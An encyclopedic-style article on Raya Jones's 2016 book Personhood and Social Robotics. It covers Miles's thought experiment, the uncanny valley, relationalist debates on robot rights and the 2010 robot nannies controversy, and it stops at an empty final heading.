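# Raya A. Jones's "Personhood and Social Robotics" (2016)

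## The book and its opening question: what would stop a perfect machine from being a person?

Raya Jones's *Personhood and Social Robotics: A Psychological Consideration* is an academic study of how people talk about social robots, machines built to keep people company, teach them or care for them. Jones, then a Reader in Cardiff University's School of Social Sciences, examines what roboticists, scientists and their critics write, and what they take for granted about being a person. The book is dated 2016, but Routledge published it in November 2015, according to Cardiff's entry in a national research assessment.

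Jones earned a doctorate at Cardiff in 1996 and has worked there since 1997, according to an author profile on The Conversation. Before turning to robots, Jones had written mostly about the self and identity, drawing on Carl Jung's psychology and on theories that the self forms through interaction with other people.

The book's stated aim concerns human-robot interaction (HRI), the research field, mostly engineering and psychology, that studies how people and robots deal with each other. HRI researchers have borrowed heavily from psychologists' descriptions of how two people interact face to face. Jones thinks they are now unknowingly running into an old impasse in psychology that goes back to a "science vs. art" dispute. Routledge doesn't explain that phrase in its summary, but Chapter 1 suggests a likely meaning: psychologists set up their field as a natural science in the late nineteenth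 century and have had trouble ever since finding room for a person's own point of view. Routledge aims the book at postgraduates and researchers in psychology, media studies, the humanities and science and technology studies (the social-scientific study of how people make and use science and technology), and at roboticists.

The ten chapters are "Problematizing Personhood Differently", "Means to Meaning", "The Semiotic Robot Hypothesis", "The Relationship Machine", "Voices in the Field: The Pragmatic Engineer, Technocentric Visionary and Inquisitive Scientist", "Rhetoric and Right Action Ahead of Robot Nannies", "Subversions of Subjectivity", "Chronotope Shifts in the Uncanny Valley", "Narrativity of the Act and the New Ontology" and "Futures in the Present Tense". Jones explains in the first chapter that Chapter 3 is about how fictional robots differ from robots that people do or might deal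 with, Chapter 5 is about how a human body comes to be a person, Chapter 7 is about the experience of exchanging a glance, and Chapter 8 is about the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people recoil from things that look almost human. This account is based on the opening of Chapter 1 and, for the rest of the book, on passages that Jones quotes or restates in later articles.

### What counts as a social robot

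Most definitions of a social robot describe a machine that deals with people in some role, such as companion, tutor or nurse. *Social Robots and Society*, a later chapter from Open Book Publishers, for example, defines a social robot as one designed to interact with human beings in interpersonal ways. Jones emphasizes the setting instead, defining social robots for the purposes of the book as "physically embodied intelligent systems that enter social spaces in community and domestic settings".

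The definition excludes search engines and automated response systems because they have no body. The "social space" is a metaphor for what people experience, so a robot nurse may enter the patients' social space while a robot surgeon or janitor in the same hospital does not. A social robot doesn't need much intelligence of its own, since some run on artificial intelligence and others have a human operator. Jones therefore treats sociality as a property of the interaction rather than something built into the machine. Strictly speaking, labour-saving appliances fall outside the definition, but if people's experience is the test, an appliance can count as a social robot when its owner treats it as company.

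The book examines discourse, a term Jones takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, for whom it involves "practices that systematically form the objects of which they speak". In this sense, engineers build a machine, but people who write and talk about robots also produce an object, whose traits need not match the machine's. A newspaper story about a "robot nurse", for example, leads readers to picture a nurse, whatever the device on the ward can do. The book is about this second object, which Jones calls a discursive production.

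### Miles's flesh-and-blood machine

Jones begins with a little-known essay by the psychologist T. R. Miles, "On the Difference Between Men and Machines", published in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science in February 1957. Miles asked readers to imagine *homo mechanisma*, a machine of flesh and blood that responds exactly as we would expect a human being to. Psychologists could measure its IQ, and psychiatrists could work out what was wrong with it. It would show affection to people who were kind to it, anger at people who tried to cheat it, and proper appreciation of a beautiful poem or sunset. On what grounds could anyone refuse to call it a person?

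Seven years earlier, Alan Turing had proposed a benchmark for artificial intelligence: how far people who interact with a machine believe they are interacting with another human. Miles starts with a machine that has passed every such test and permanently fools everybody, so its behaviour can no longer help us decide whether it is a person.

One could refuse to call the machine a person because it was not born naturally. Miles rejected this ground, and Jones reports the rejection without going into the reasons. Most people would appeal to consciousness instead. According to the abstract of Miles's paper, nobody could ever check the claim that a man has consciousness and the machine lacks it, because the machine by stipulation does everything that a man does. Miles was writing when many philosophers held that a factual claim nobody could check has no meaning, and he judged this one unverifiable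 "and therefore senseless". But he was also unhappy with saying that no difference remains once every difference in behaviour has gone, since that treats consciousness as if it were only a way of behaving.

Miles's solution was the body-schema, a notion from the neurologist Henry Head. A body-schema is a creature's working model of its own body: where its limbs are, how long they are, and how they fit together. The model changes with every movement and mostly operates below awareness. It helps a person find their own nose in the dark. According to Miles, "awareness in relation to a body-schema" distinguishes a man from a machine.

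Jones first gives the criterion in a shorter form, that *homo mechanisma* lacks a body-schema. This version has become less convincing. Jones points out that engineers have made progress in giving artificial systems a body-schema. A robot arm that keeps a model of its own joints would seem to have a simple one. The longer version is stronger because it requires awareness as well as the model. But a critic could object that Miles has reintroduced consciousness under another name, and that this awareness would be no easier to verify in the machine than consciousness. Miles maintained that his answer avoided both of the difficulties he had raised.

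The argument does not have to work for Jones's purposes. It is interesting because a psychologist, once behaviour was no longer any help, turned to our capacity to be aware of our own embodiment. Jones calls this subjectivity, by which she means having a point of view of one's own and being aware of having it. That seems a fair reading of the longer form, with the small difference that the abstract uses "man" and "machine" where Jones writes about persons. A being might fail to be human and still be a person, which is what some roboticists hope for.

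### From "as-if" to "what-if"

Miles was looking for the rule people already use to tell a person from a thing. Jones quotes the researchers Karl MacDorman and Stephen Cowley, who want a different rule. They wrote in 2006 that the field should aim at "the creation of an artificial person" and define "person" in language that does not presume human superiority. Jones grants that not everyone in robotics agrees, but takes even a few such statements as evidence that the conventional idea of a person is being challenged. The challenge does not depend on deception, since Honda's ASIMO and Sony's QRIO are caricatures of the human form that their makers did not intend to fool anyone.

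Miles described his machine as a subject of "fantastic speculation". Jones contrasts this with a paper the philosopher Steve Torrance published half a century later, *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008). The paper asks whether it might ever be right to extend the rights in the UN's declaration to humanoids that we take to have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning no felt experience.

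*A Robust View of Machine Ethics* (2005), a forerunner of that paper, gives clearer reasons for treating this as a practical matter. Torrance expected humanoid robots to proliferate within the next century or so, and thought the question of their rights and responsibilities could mark as great a watershed as the arrival of information technology. Some of the trouble would come well before any robot had feelings. People already rage at washing machines that break down, and they may be unable to help resenting or thanking a machine that looks and talks like them. Computers can also make decisions that matter morally. In Torrance's example, a ski resort lets a computer system decide whether a piste should open on a given day. We might hold the system accountable in some sense, while thinking that it has no interests of its own.

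Torrance sets out an argument against giving humanoid robots rights, which he calls the Organic view. On this view, a moral agent needs a kind of rationality that draws on empathy, so it must be sentient, that is, able to feel. Sentience in turn requires the self-organisation and self-maintenance of living things. A humanoid that runs on a computer lacks these, however clever it is, so it is neither a full moral agent nor something that we owe concern for its own sake. Jones writes that Torrance endorses the view, which is a little strong, since he allows that it may be incorrect and asks only that people working on machine ethics take it seriously.

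Miles and Torrance were worrying about rather different creatures, and with different degrees of urgency. In the 2005 version, Torrance draws the line between organisms and machines, and counts artificial organisms as organisms. Miles's *Homo mechanisma* is flesh and blood. If its flesh maintains itself as ours does, Torrance's argument gives no reason to exclude it, but the argument would exclude a steel robot that behaved identically.

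Jones wants to bring out the urgency, writing that an old fantasy has turned "from a playful as-if to a realistic what-if". People thinking in the as-if way imagine something they don't expect to see in order to find out what a concept means, while those asking what-if do expect it and want to know what to do when it arrives. Jones keeps a certain distance from this expectation, remarking that Torrance's problem will become real "at least according to those who raise it". But the expectation alone changes the conversation, which is why Jones separates talk about robots that people may actually meet from talk about the robots of novels and films.

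### The subjectivity paradox

If subjectivity is what makes someone a person, anyone who believes that people are machines must explain how a machine can have it. Jones traces the problem to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the French physician who wrote *L'Homme machine* in the 1740s. René Descartes had divided thinking substance from extended substance, or mind from matter, and relied on God to connect them. La Mettrie rejected the idea of a separate thinking substance and wrote, "Let us then conclude boldly that man is a machine." He held that the body itself thinks, wills and feels, and he trusted future research to prove it.

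Jones's account of the problem comes from De Vos's *From La Mettrie's voluptuous machine man to the perverse core of psychology* (2011). Even if we attribute to the body everything once attributed to the mind, someone is still looking at the result. De Vos, drawing on the philosopher Marc De Kesel, calls this leftover the zero level of subjectivity, an empty point from which people look upon themselves. More science of the same kind will not get rid of this point, because objective science needs it too: scientists have to stand outside what they observe.

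At one of his seminars in the 1950s, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan urged his audience to read La Mettrie. On De Vos's reading, Lacan thought La Mettrie was among the first to see that science gives people a second kind of body, made of symbols and mathematics. A patient studying their own blood results is looking at a body of this kind. Jones describes this symbolic body as having zero subjectivity. The paradox is that only a subject, such as the patient reading the results, can imagine being a thing without subjectivity.

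This has been an issue in psychology since it became a science. In his 1879 essay "Are we automata?", William James questioned the neurologists' view that subjective states are mere by-products of brain activity. More than a century later, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a brain mechanism through which emotion may guide reasoning and decisions, and offered it as a way to reunite the mind and body that Descartes had separated. Researchers dispute the details, but Jones is struck by the widespread faith that neuroscience will eventually explain subjectivity, which looks like a triumph for La Mettrie. If a brain produces a self by some mechanism, engineers could conceivably copy that mechanism and build a self-aware machine.

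La Mettrie's readers had to imagine themselves as machines without subjectivity, whereas people now imagine machines that have it. Jones starts the study from that act of imagining.

Jones later drew a stronger conclusion from the paradox than it easily supports. *Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton* (Jones, 2017) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who believes that humans are machines and that a machine of silicon and steel could in principle have genuine emotions and consciousness. Jones finds it ironic that Brooks needs creative imagination to say so, since that is the quality that makes humans special and that no algorithm could reproduce. Brooks could easily reply that the thought "I am a machine" requires a thinker but doesn't show how the thinker works, and that if he is right, imagining is something some machines do. The paradox is more convincing as a warning to theorists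 that they need a point of view even to write an account of people that leaves it out.

The question also bears on design. Jones acknowledges that a social robot may not need anything like human consciousness to do its job; it may matter more that people experience the encounter as natural. Engineers therefore work on the illusion of eye contact or emotion. But asking what would make a fake good enough means asking about someone's experience, and the mechanics of meeting another person's eye differ from the feeling of a shared glance. Jones thinks the lack of that feeling could make people uneasy with humanoid robots. On the social model of personhood, which Jones finds throughout the talk about robots, a sense of self arises in such meetings between an "I" and a "You".

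Jones says in the first chapter that the book leaves out the large literature on machine consciousness. The decision makes sense given the subject, because people can imagine a robot with feelings, argue about it and design products around it whether or not any robot feels anything. But Torrance's question about rights depends largely on sentience. Without addressing sentience, Jones can examine what people assume when they propose to count robots as persons, but cannot settle whether Torrance's humanoids would have any claim to rights.

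## How talk about robots turns a machine into someone

### Households and their Roombas

Some owners of the Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, come to treat it as company. For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 households in the Atlanta area that had never owned a robotic appliance, and followed them for six months. They visited each home five times, starting before the robot arrived, except for one household that dropped out after the fourth visit.

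On that first visit people expected a tool, and talked about clean floors and whether loose wires and toys would be a problem. Their attitude changed as soon as they had run the robot once. On a seven-point scale, the adults' average rating for emotional attachment rose from 3.9 to 4.4, and for intelligence from 3.6 to 4.0. The rise for usefulness in cleaning was not statistically significant. Two boys aged three and six chased the robot shouting "It's alive!" Within two weeks, 13 households had named their Roomba. Nineteen talked to it and referred to it as male or female, three bought it costumes, and two took it on holiday.

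Much of this faded. The researchers recorded only six new names after the first two weeks, and at six months 12 households still talked to the robot. By then people had worked out a cleaning routine and saw the Roomba mainly as a tool again. The early figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers asked directly about names and personalities and gave participants a checklist of things other owners had done, including naming their robots.

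Sung and colleagues concluded that a Roomba can act as "a mediator that enhances social relationships among household members", and they built a framework to describe its changing relationships with the home around it. Jones objects that little of this is special to robots, since a washing machine or a television also has a changing relationship with the home, and people often treat their cars and computers as if they were human. Even so, Jones thinks people talk about robots in a peculiar way, in which the machine leaps "out of the material environment and into the social".

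In Sung and colleagues' study, householders tended to forgive a Roomba when it broke a full-sized mirror or damaged furniture because they thought it was still learning about the home, although this model could not map a house. The robots mostly ended up as tools, but Sung and colleagues still suggest that designers consider making robots that greet people and wave, and they predict that future household robots will serve more as social actors.

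But talk can't be the whole explanation, because participants said that the Roomba's movements made it seem alive. An earlier study by Forlizzi, summarized by Sung and colleagues, compared the Roomba with a lightweight upright Hoover. The Roomba made cleaning a concern for the whole household and was still in use a year later. By then the Hoover's owners had replaced it with another vacuum cleaner. When a machine moves around by itself, people seem to treat it socially in ways they don't treat an ordinary appliance. Jones's point is more convincing as a claim about what happens next, when people describe how they treat the machine and draw conclusions about it.

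### What makes a robot "social"?

In *What makes a robot 'social'?*, Jones (2017) uses the term "AI-without-algorithms" for the discursive production, which is the robot as people talk and write about it. Jones uses this term because writers describing how people behave towards a robot have little need to mention its software. People can therefore describe a robot vacuum cleaner as learning its way around a house even if it cannot map one.

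The meaning of "social" in "social robot" has changed. In 1999 the roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn defined social robots as embodied agents with abilities that engineers could try to build: recognizing each other, interpreting the world in terms of their own experience, and communicating with and learning from one another. Ten years later, Hegel and colleagues wrote that "a social robot is a robot plus a social interface", where the interface is all the attributes that lead an observer to judge the robot a social partner. Under this later definition, a Roomba could count as social in a household that chats to it, even though it doesn't meet Dautenhahn's.

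Jones takes the change as a sign that roboticists are moving from treating sociality as a trait of the robot to treating it as a property of the interaction. But this conflates interaction with an observer's judgement, which is what Hegel's definition depends on. Someone watching a robot through a window can judge it to be good company without ever interacting with it.

In one case Jones discusses, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and met Cog, a humanoid robot that made eye contact and followed her movements. She had to fight an instinct to react to "him" as a person. Jones considers this a powerful illusion rather than participation in an interaction. In another case, a researcher named Straub placed an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro in an Austrian café. When a hidden operator controlled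 it, visitors seemed to give the robot an identity of its own and forget about the operator. They judged the android to be a social partner, although it was the operator who was responding to them.

Removing the operator would not settle the matter either. Dominey and Warneken built a robot arm that took turns with a person to move the pieces of a wooden puzzle. They presented it as proof that engineers can turn the mental process behind human cooperation into algorithms. Critics replied that Dominey and Warneken had looked for what makes cooperation possible, while the philosophers they drew on were asking what makes an act social. Jones broadly agrees with the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who described a social act as a dynamic whole and held that we cannot understand any part of it by itself. For example, one person's arm going up and down is part of a handshake only because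 of what the other person is doing and what both take it to mean.

### How a robot becomes a "You"

Jones argues that the ordinary words used about robots imply that a robot is someone, which engineers rarely say outright. In a 2009 article on robots in healthcare, Diocaretz and van den Herik wrote that a personal relationship with a robot involves "inherent trust in order to build love and friendship". We trust a machine when we rely on it to work, and we may love an object that has sentimental value. But when a writer uses both words about a relationship, the robot starts to sound like somebody who might trust and love us in return, even though nobody has argued that it can.

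The phrase "working together" has a similar effect. In a 2007 survey of human-robot interaction, Goodrich and Schultz defined interaction as "the process of working together to accomplish a goal". They had in mind tasks such as rescuing survivors or exploring terrain. The goal of such tasks lies outside both the operator and the machine, and "working together" means little more than that their actions are coordinated. A companion robot has no such outside goal, because its job is to keep someone company. If we say that this robot and its owner are "working together", we are already treating it as a partner in conversation.

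These examples show that the wording lets readers shift from one meaning to another, but not how many readers do so, and some engineers may use "trust" in a narrow technical sense. Jones reads texts closely, which is a good way to spot such shifts but can't measure their effects. One could measure them by giving people the same robot with two different descriptions and comparing how they treat it.

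### The social model of personhood

Calling a robot "You" matters because, on the social model of personhood, people come to have a self by meeting a "You". Mead gave the best-known account of this process. Language, as a system of symbols, lets speakers refer to themselves, so that "the physical organism can become an object to itself". Children hear other people call them greedy or brave and in time learn to look at their own behaviour in the same way. By taking on the attitudes of the people they share their lives with, they come to experience themselves as selves.

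Jones describes the model as indigenous to Western individualism, even though it makes the self depend on other people. This is perhaps because only a culture that sees each person as a separate unit needs a theory of how those units form. Jones quotes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who called the Western idea of the person as a "bounded, unique" whole peculiar among the world's cultures. Japan and South Korea lead much of the robotics industry, so in practice the Western model mixes with collectivist ideas of the self and with Buddhist and Confucian thought.

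If selves arise from sharing contexts with others, it seems people could also become selves by sharing contexts with robots. Jones says sociologists who follow Mead have reason to find this plausible, but does not accept it. Jones complains that later versions of Mead's idea often replace the question of subjectivity with a description of how people talk about themselves. A man who lives with a robot may well start to describe himself differently, but this doesn't show whether the robot had any attitude towards him that he could take on.

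Jones had already developed part of this criticism in a 2013 article, *Relationalism through Social Robotics*. The article describes a "nascent relational turn" in which researchers became interested in human-robot relationships and their ethics as companies tried to put robots into social roles. Jones argued that these researchers were reproducing psychology's dominant way of theorizing about the self, the "I-You-Me" model. Roughly, I meet You, and through your response I form an idea of Me. In Jones's view, theorists who use the model consistently favour what happens between people over what happens within them. This bias makes it easy to insert a robot into the model, because a machine can supply the outward half of an exchange. As a corrective, Jones suggested perspectives grouped under the name "ecological relationalism". Jones's later use of James Gibson's ecological psychology, which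 studies animals together with their surroundings, gives some idea of what this might involve.

### The uncanny valley and "ontological dissonance"

People can address a robot as a "You" and still recoil when they meet it. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that machines seem more familiar as they become more humanlike, until they are so humanlike that they seem eerie. The "uncanny valley" is the sudden drop this produces on his graph of familiarity against human likeness.

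MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, discuss an explanation based on categories. People find things disturbing when they cross the boundary between two familiar kinds, as the undead do in horror films. The anthropologist Mary Douglas used this idea to explain some of the dietary laws of Leviticus. Pigs have cloven hoofs but do not chew the cud, so they fit no approved category. A humanlike robot is more disturbing because one of the two categories is our own, and it might threaten the worldview that gives our lives meaning. Jones quotes the suggestion that robots are "potential transgressors" as one compelling explanation, but MacDorman and colleagues posed it as a question and credited the affirmative answer to another researcher, Christopher Ramey.

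The evidence for this account is mixed. MacDorman and colleagues thought that an android double would be less threatening in Japan, where Buddhist and neo-Confucian traditions draw no sharp line between mind and machine. But when they tested the automatic associations of university staff in Japan and the United States, both groups associated humans more than robots with pleasant things, and robots more than humans with weapons. This doesn't refute the account, because the test concerned robots in general rather than near-perfect copies of people. Some studies also suggest that the uncanny valley applies to inanimate stimuli, which would mean that a threat to human identity cannot be its only cause. In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon*, Yamada and Sasaki (2025) discuss an experiment with abstract figures, and they are still debating whether the eeriness comes from difficulty in categorizing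 a thing or from failing to categorize it at all.

If the trouble lies in our categories, we could widen "person" to include electromechanical persons as well as human ones. MacDorman and Cowley (2006), in *Long-term relationships as a benchmark for robot personhood*, start from the idea that a human body makes itself into a person by becoming attuned to how its actions affect others emotionally. They ask whether a robot body could do the same. It would have to construct its own identity, take on different roles and be selective about its friends. Their main test is whether it can sustain long-term relationships, which means continually recreating itself. A Roomba would fail, however fond its owners were, because only they keep the relationship going.

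Jones makes a similar point about boundaries but prefers the term "ontological dissonance", which suggests a clash over what kind of being one is facing. Jones objects that the proposed remedy is only an intellectual exercise at present, because no robot of the required sort exists. The remedy also leaves the problem of subjectivity unsolved, because a new category can't supply the feeling of a shared glance, which Jones describes as "the meeting of two souls". We can classify a robot as a person and still feel that nobody is looking back. Jones illustrates the shared glance with Byron's scene at the gate of Heaven, where the archangel Michael and Satan, though enemies, share a glance "of great politeness".

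The second reply is better, and it suggests a test. The unease should fade among people who sincerely come to accept robots as persons if categories cause it, but some should remain if Jones is right. MacDorman and Cowley could answer that a robot which met all their conditions might really be aware of the person looking at it. Jones leaves machine consciousness out of the book and so has no argument that it couldn't be.

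### Does treating a robot as a person make it one?

Jones can easily be read as saying that people confer personhood, so that a robot becomes a person once enough of us treat it as one. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, lists Jones's 2013 article among works that advocate relationalism, the approach that bases a robot's moral standing (its claim to consideration) on how humans relate to it.

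Most philosophers who write about moral standing look for a property of the being itself. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, for example, argues that a being's body and underlying architecture should matter only insofar as they affect its psychological and social properties. Being made of silicon wouldn't justify a different moral status, just as skin colour and ancestry don't. Torrance's Organic view also relies on properties, but it is much less favourable to computers.

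Philosophers disagree about which properties count, and the leading candidates, such as consciousness, are hard to detect from outside. Miles's flesh-and-blood machine raised the same problem. In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed avoiding it by starting with how a robot appears to us within a particular relationship and the wider society, rather than first establishing what the robot really is. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he extends this approach to ask what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all. David Gunkel, drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, goes further. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he argues that a thing's moral and legal situation depends on how it stands in relation to us and how we decide to respond to it, and that its essence does not determine that situation.

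Sætra objects that relationalism keeps human values and perspectives at the centre, indirectly relies on properties, and may have absurd implications in borderline cases. The Roomba shows how the last objection might work. If its standing depended on how its household related to it, it would have gained standing in the first fortnight and lost some by the sixth month, though the machine itself had not changed. More seriously, a creature that could suffer but that nobody had ever met or cared about would seem, on this view, to have no standing at all.

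Relationalists can reasonably reply to the Roomba case that they are concerned with a society's language and history, not the moods of one family. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, emphasizes the role of language and appearance in how we come to care about robots, and asks for "less certainty and more caution and patience" about moral standing. Gunkel can add that the search for the right property has a bad history, since people once classed women, children and slaves as things. That history is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure they have found the property that matters, but it doesn't show that relationships determine moral standing. If slaveholders were wrong at the time, and not only by the way we relate to people now, then something about the people they enslaved must have given them moral standing even then.

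Jones agrees with the relationalists that engineers can't install sociality in a robot as they would a camera, and also thinks that people become selves through their relationships. But a relationship needs two points of view, and Jones holds that robots have so far entered the space between an "I" and a "You" only "in human imagination". When a household talks to its Roomba, the people imagine both sides of the relationship. The 2013 article describes a relational turn in robotics and criticizes its biases without joining it. Showing how people come to treat a machine as someone also doesn't establish what we owe it.

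Jones's position still has some tension. Parents talk to a baby as a "You" long before it can answer, and on the social model this is part of how the baby becomes a person. So treating something as a "You" must sometimes help to make it one. Jones could reply that this works because the baby has feelings and a developing point of view, and responds to its parents from the start, whereas a Roomba has nothing that the treatment could develop. That seems right about the Roomba, but the reply relies on what the baby is like inside, and MacDorman and Cowley hope to build a robot that is similar in that respect.

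## The "robot nannies" debate and companion robots for children

If parents help make a baby a person by talking to it as a "You", it matters who looks after the baby. Jones (2018), in *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare*, traces the British argument over childcare robots to the 2008 Cheltenham Science Festival. There, robotics professor Noel Sharkey said that parents might find it "all too easy to leave the kids with a robot" and watch them in a corner of the computer screen. This might keep the children safe and entertained, but he wondered whether it could lead to "a generation of social misfits". The Daily Telegraph ran the story under a headline about "robot nannies".

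### The argument from attachment

Noel and Amanda Sharkey made the full case two years later in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). They worried mainly about children up to age five whose parents leave them regularly, or almost entirely, with a robot. They had no objection to robots as toys or in classrooms. Companies in Japan and South Korea were already making robots that could recognize a child's face, set quizzes and send pictures to a parent's phone. The Sharkeys also quoted online reviews of a simple Hello Kitty robot, including one by a mother who said it kept her 18-month-old "occupied for hours on end", though they could not confirm that the reviews were genuine.

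Their argument depends on attachment theory, which John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed to explain the bond between young children and their carers. Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt, replying to the Sharkeys in *Strange Carers*, define an attachment figure as someone a child prefers to others when unsure or frightened, uses as a base for exploring, and mourns when they are gone. The attachment is secure if the child has learned to expect that this person will be there and respond. An insecure attachment can still be strong, since a child may cling to a parent whose reactions are unpredictable.

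The Sharkeys argue that children will form relationships with robots. In one study they cite, preschoolers described Sony's robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog in much the same terms, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times. The Sharkeys also argue that secure attachment requires a carer who can read a child's signals and respond appropriately. A robot might recognize a sad face and say something cheerful, but a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from one who has suffered abuse. Mothers who misread their babies, for example by trying to play with tired babies, tend to have insecurely attached children. The Sharkeys conclude that a child who relied on a robot would form an insecure attachment at best, and would more likely develop an attachment disorder.

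It would be unethical to test this directly by having robots raise children. The Sharkeys' nearest evidence was Harry Harlow's experiments on baby monkeys in the 1950s. Monkeys that grew up with a cloth-covered dummy clung to it and were braver when it was there, but they also rocked their bodies and behaved abnormally towards other monkeys. The Sharkeys infer that a robot might be better than no carer, but only as a last resort. They concede that occasional use may do no more harm than a few hours of television. This is a large concession, because most parents who buy a robot will presumably use it only occasionally.

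The Sharkeys also thought there was a gap in the law. In a British case from 2004, a couple received two-year sentences for leaving their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours, on about three occasions, while they were at work. If the couple had worked close by and had a robot that watched the child and alerted them to danger, the Sharkeys thought neglect would have been difficult to prove, because emotional harm is harder to establish in court than physical danger.

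### The commentators' replies

The journal Interaction Studies (2010) published the article with 18 commentaries. In their reply, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) report that nearly every commentator thought exclusive care by robots was a bad idea. The commentators disagreed about whether it would happen and whether smaller amounts of robot care would do any harm.

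Petters and colleagues thought that a child with a human parent in charge would become attached to the parent, and that the robot would be more like a nurse who carries out a doctor's plan. Parents who used a robot selfishly might well damage their child's trust, but mainly through their own behaviour. This answers much of the worry about part-time care, but not the worry about children whose parents are hardly ever there. Carsten Zoll and Caroline Spielhagen disagreed, arguing that even part-time care might affect attachment because a robot that responds to a child, unlike television, invites a relationship. They wanted evidence that robots benefit children, not only that they do no harm.

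Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, expected parents to treat robots much as they treat television. She was concerned, though, that some children might come to prefer robots because they are more predictable than people, and so bond less with parents and friends. The roboticist Javier Movellan was among the least worried. According to the Sharkeys, he argued that children over 12 months would already have formed their primary attachments, and he found the call for regulation overzealous.

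The Sharkeys had expected robot nannies to come into use through misleading advertising. Blay Whitby's commentary helped persuade them that it was more likely to happen through well-intentioned parents who set a time limit, then gradually relax it because they work long hours.

They defended focusing on the extreme case by comparing it to how engineers test a system, pushing it until it breaks and then working backwards to find where the trouble began. But working backwards requires evidence about moderate use, and there was hardly any in 2010.

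### Jones's three dimensions and the technological imagination

Jones analysed the special issue in Chapter 6 of the book and summarized the result in a 2017 conference paper. The 29 writers, including the Sharkeys, differed in whether they leaned utopian or dystopian, argued from facts or speculation, and started from the technology or child psychology. Jones holds that none of these three dimensions reduces to another, so a dystopian text may start from either the technology or child psychology. Zoll and Spielhagen start from child psychology.

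Jim Isaak's 2017 blog article for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers shows why the third dimension is useful. Isaak warned that strangers could hack a child's robot to watch the child, that companies could use it to sell products to children, and that courts would struggle with cases in which a robot hurt someone. These warnings are sensible, but Jones would class them as technology-led because Isaak doesn't mention how growing up with the device might affect a child's emotional development. Sorting people only into supporters and opponents would put Isaak and the Sharkeys on the same side, even though better security would remove some of Isaak's worries and none of the Sharkeys' about attachment.

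Jones also criticizes the Sharkeys' title because "robot nanny" brings to mind an android Mary Poppins. Readers can easily dismiss that image as science fiction and may then overlook the more realistic danger that busy parents will rely on remote monitoring. This is another example of the robot as a discursive production. The criticism applies more to the title than to the article, which discusses remote monitoring at length.

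Jones uses the term "technological imagination" for the habit of seeing social issues in terms of what technology can do about them. The term adapts the sociologist C. Wright Mills's "sociological imagination", which looks at social phenomena for what they reveal about how a society works. Asked whether a robot could be a child's best friend, someone with a technological imagination thinks about the machine's abilities. On a web page called "A Friend to Play With", the makers of iPal, a child-sized companion robot, told parents that it had 25 motors and a sound system with three watts per channel, but did not discuss whether a child needs such a friend.

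Jones thinks that any answer to whether companion robots for children are needed would reflect personal values rather than evidence. That seems too strong, since researchers could compare children who spend their afternoons with a robot and children who go to an after-school club. Jones does cite a 2007 paper reporting that people who bought robots typically lost interest after less than ten hours in total. Roboticists usually treated this as a fault to fix with new features. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates toys that can make up a new story on request.

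### How "childcare robots" became "companions"

The 2018 article examines what a parent might read online about childcare robots before encountering one. Its main case is iPal, which Avatar Mind launched in autumn 2016, mainly in China, for children aged three to eight who might spend a few hours a day alone. The company's founder called iPal perfect for the time between the end of school and the parents' return from work, while Noel Sharkey told The Guardian, "This is awful".

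In October and November 2016, the English website described iPal as "your child's best friend" and said that it was "not a cold, unfeeling machine" and would be happy when the child was happy. Parents could control it by phone and check on their child from anywhere. By spring 2017, the company had reduced the "best friend" page to part of a slide show. It also removed the page about remote monitoring from the English site, but kept the Chinese version until autumn 2017. Jones interprets these changes as damage limitation after the bad press, but acknowledges that the company was also advertising new uses for the robot.

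Other companies changed their labels too. In 2005 the Japanese company NEC announced a "Childcare Robot PaPeRo", but companies later sold similar machines as "companions" or "home robots" and mentioned childcare only in the small print. A companion is a child's equal and does not replace a parent, so the new label avoids the objection to robot nannies without answering it. Bryson predicted in 2010 that companies would sell such robots as toys or monitors to avoid liability if a child came to harm. Fear of lawsuits would explain the new labels about as well as fear of bad publicity, and we can't tell from the web pages alone which it was.

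Jones found that technology enthusiasts wrote most of this material and that few writers consulted psychologists. An engineer who knows a lot about sensors may sound just as authoritative about child development, and readers may mistake this for expert opinion, which Jones calls an "illusion of expertise". For example, Avatar Mind advertised its staff's experience in artificial intelligence, motion control and power management, but mentioned no experts in child psychology.

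Movellan, a principal investigator on a project that placed robots in a university preschool, told Wired in 2010 that parents would accept robots once they saw them making children better people: "stronger, smarter, happier, more sociable and more affective". Jones objects that the project tested the robot's design and collected no data on learning or social development. Jones adds that the claim implies children whose parents can't afford robots will grow up weaker, duller and sadder. This doesn't quite follow, because missing a benefit is not the same as being harmed. But Movellan's claim would give governments a reason to buy robots for every school, and Jones is right to want evidence before anyone tells parents and taxpayers they have a duty to buy them.

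The article interprets a sample of web pages, which limits what it can show. According to the conference paper, which discusses many of the same pages, Jones found 52 items through Google searches in April 2017 and analysed 36 closely. One was an April Fool's story about a drone leading preschoolers across a street, which Jones kept because some readers might believe it. Google tailors results to the user's location, which may be why British newspapers were so prominent. Jones also left out articles behind paywalls and projects with robots in schools or with autistic children. Much of what psychologists publish probably falls into these categories, so leaving them out may have made psychologists look scarcer than they were. The sample also can't show what parents believed after reading the pages available to them.

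### Evidence from talking toys

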